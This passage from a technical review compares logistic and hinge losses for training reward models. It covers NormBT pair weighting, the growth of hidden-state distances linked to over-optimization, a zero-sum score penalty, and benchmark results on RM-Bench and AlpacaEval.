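The gain in reasoning appeared in all four settings, and the extra correct answers were concentrated among pairs with small distances, as the explanation predicts. NormBT also did better when the scorer was used to choose the best of up to about 400 responses and a larger reward model evaluated the choice. The method depends on good labels because it gives more weight to pairs of nearly identical responses, which raters often find hardest to tell apart.

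The same weight would work with a hinge loss, where it would make all updates below the margin about equally large. The experiments didn't include a hinge loss, but they did include the logistic loss with a margin based on ratings, which lowered the average by 1.0 point with Gemma-2B and 0.5 with Llama. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same change to the loss raised the average by about 2 points, also with Gemma-2B and samples of Unified-Feedback. If a margin can help one group and hurt another on such similar tests, a half-point difference between the hinge and logistic losses in one experiment is weak evidence that either loss is better.

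### Hidden states that keep growing

Hong and colleagues studied why scorers become over-optimized, meaning that they keep improving on familiar data while stagnating or getting worse on new data. They found that the length of w hardly changes during training and stays near 1, so a score gap of 5 requires two hidden states at least about 5 apart. Since the logistic loss always falls as the gap widens, training keeps moving the hidden states apart. The average distance between them grew, and so did the spread of distances, with a long tail of very large ones. The researchers argue that over-optimization is mainly caused by the uneven lengths of the hidden states.

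A hinge loss has this problem only in part, because it stops pushing the hidden states apart once the gap reaches the margin. Two hidden states must be at least 1 apart for a margin of 1 and at least 30 apart for a margin of 30, so how much this helps depends on the margin, which neither experiment reports.

The hinge gained at most 0.4 points on unfamiliar responses with Llama and nothing with Qwen. If growing hidden states were the main problem, a hinge with a modest margin should do clearly better. Perhaps the margin was too large to limit growth, or perhaps the lengths of the hidden states matter less than the researchers think. Their plots show these lengths only for the logistic loss, with and without the zero-sum penalty, and not for the hinge.

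Results for two other losses in the experiment give the theory mixed support. One loss added binary cross-entropy to the logistic loss, and this addition pushes the scores further apart. As predicted, it did worse than the logistic loss alone. The other divided the score gap by √(s₁² + s₂²), so that larger scores alone would not reduce the loss. It did worst of all, which suggests that the lengths of the hidden states carry useful information.

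The zero-sum penalty adds

λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

to the loss. The paper's formula for its gradient grows with each response's own score, but differentiating the penalty gives the batch average, which is the same for every response. A pair with scores of 10 and −10 adds nothing to that average, while a pair with scores of 30 and 28 adds a lot. Over many random batches, the penalty therefore discourages the scores for whole prompts from drifting up or down. Neither the logistic nor the hinge loss prevents this drift, so the penalty might help a hinge-trained scorer too.

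Hong and colleagues then trained language models on the rewards, but only with the two logistic versions. In the first test, ArmoRM's score for the language model's responses stopped improving halfway through training with the plain scorer but kept rising with the penalized one. In a second test, with 8-billion-parameter scorers trained on the Skywork data, switching from the plain scorer to the penalized one raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 9.0% and made responses 39% shorter. The plain scorer in this test was Skywork's released model, so the two scorers may have differed in more than the penalty.

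On RM-Bench, those two scorers had nearly the same overall accuracy, at 70.1 and 70.2. The penalized one was better on pairs with subtle differences (52.1 against 47.8) and worse on easy pairs (85.0 against 88.4). A stronger penalty increased both differences. The gain on subtle pairs may matter more than the drop on easy ones, because earlier work found that accuracy on subtle pairs best predicts how well a language model trained on the reward performs.

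### Reward models in 2026

The logistic loss remains the default. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the canonical way to build a reward model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) both describe it as part of the standard recipe. The hinge loss appears only as a baseline in *Skywork-Reward* and in Hong and colleagues' work.

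Most current changes do not alter the shape of the loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) weights each pair by the strength of the preference, citing the earlier result that this worked better than a margin. It also trains a reward model that writes a critique before giving a score. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the plain logistic loss but stops training after two passes over the data to avoid learning brittle patterns.

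A larger change is to train on ratings of individual responses instead of pairs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression on ratings did much better than the logistic pairwise loss across many base models, although the gap was much smaller for the stronger ones. Regression needs a rating for every response, so it can't use datasets that record only which response was preferred.

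Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, used the logistic loss to train a scorer for the quality of a model's reasoning. All of its 103,000 training pairs consist of two solutions with correct final answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

V × (0.8 + 0.2σ(s)),

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The arbitrary zero of a pairwise score does limited harm here, because a correct solution always earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one nothing. With a hinge loss, the choice of margin would also affect how strongly the reward separates good reasoning from bad.

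An AI judge labeled these pairs several times in both orders, and the researchers kept only those with a consistent winner. This filtering removes many of the close and contradictory preferences where the hinge loss should do worst, so a hinge-trained scorer would probably order the remaining pairs about as well as a logistic-trained one.
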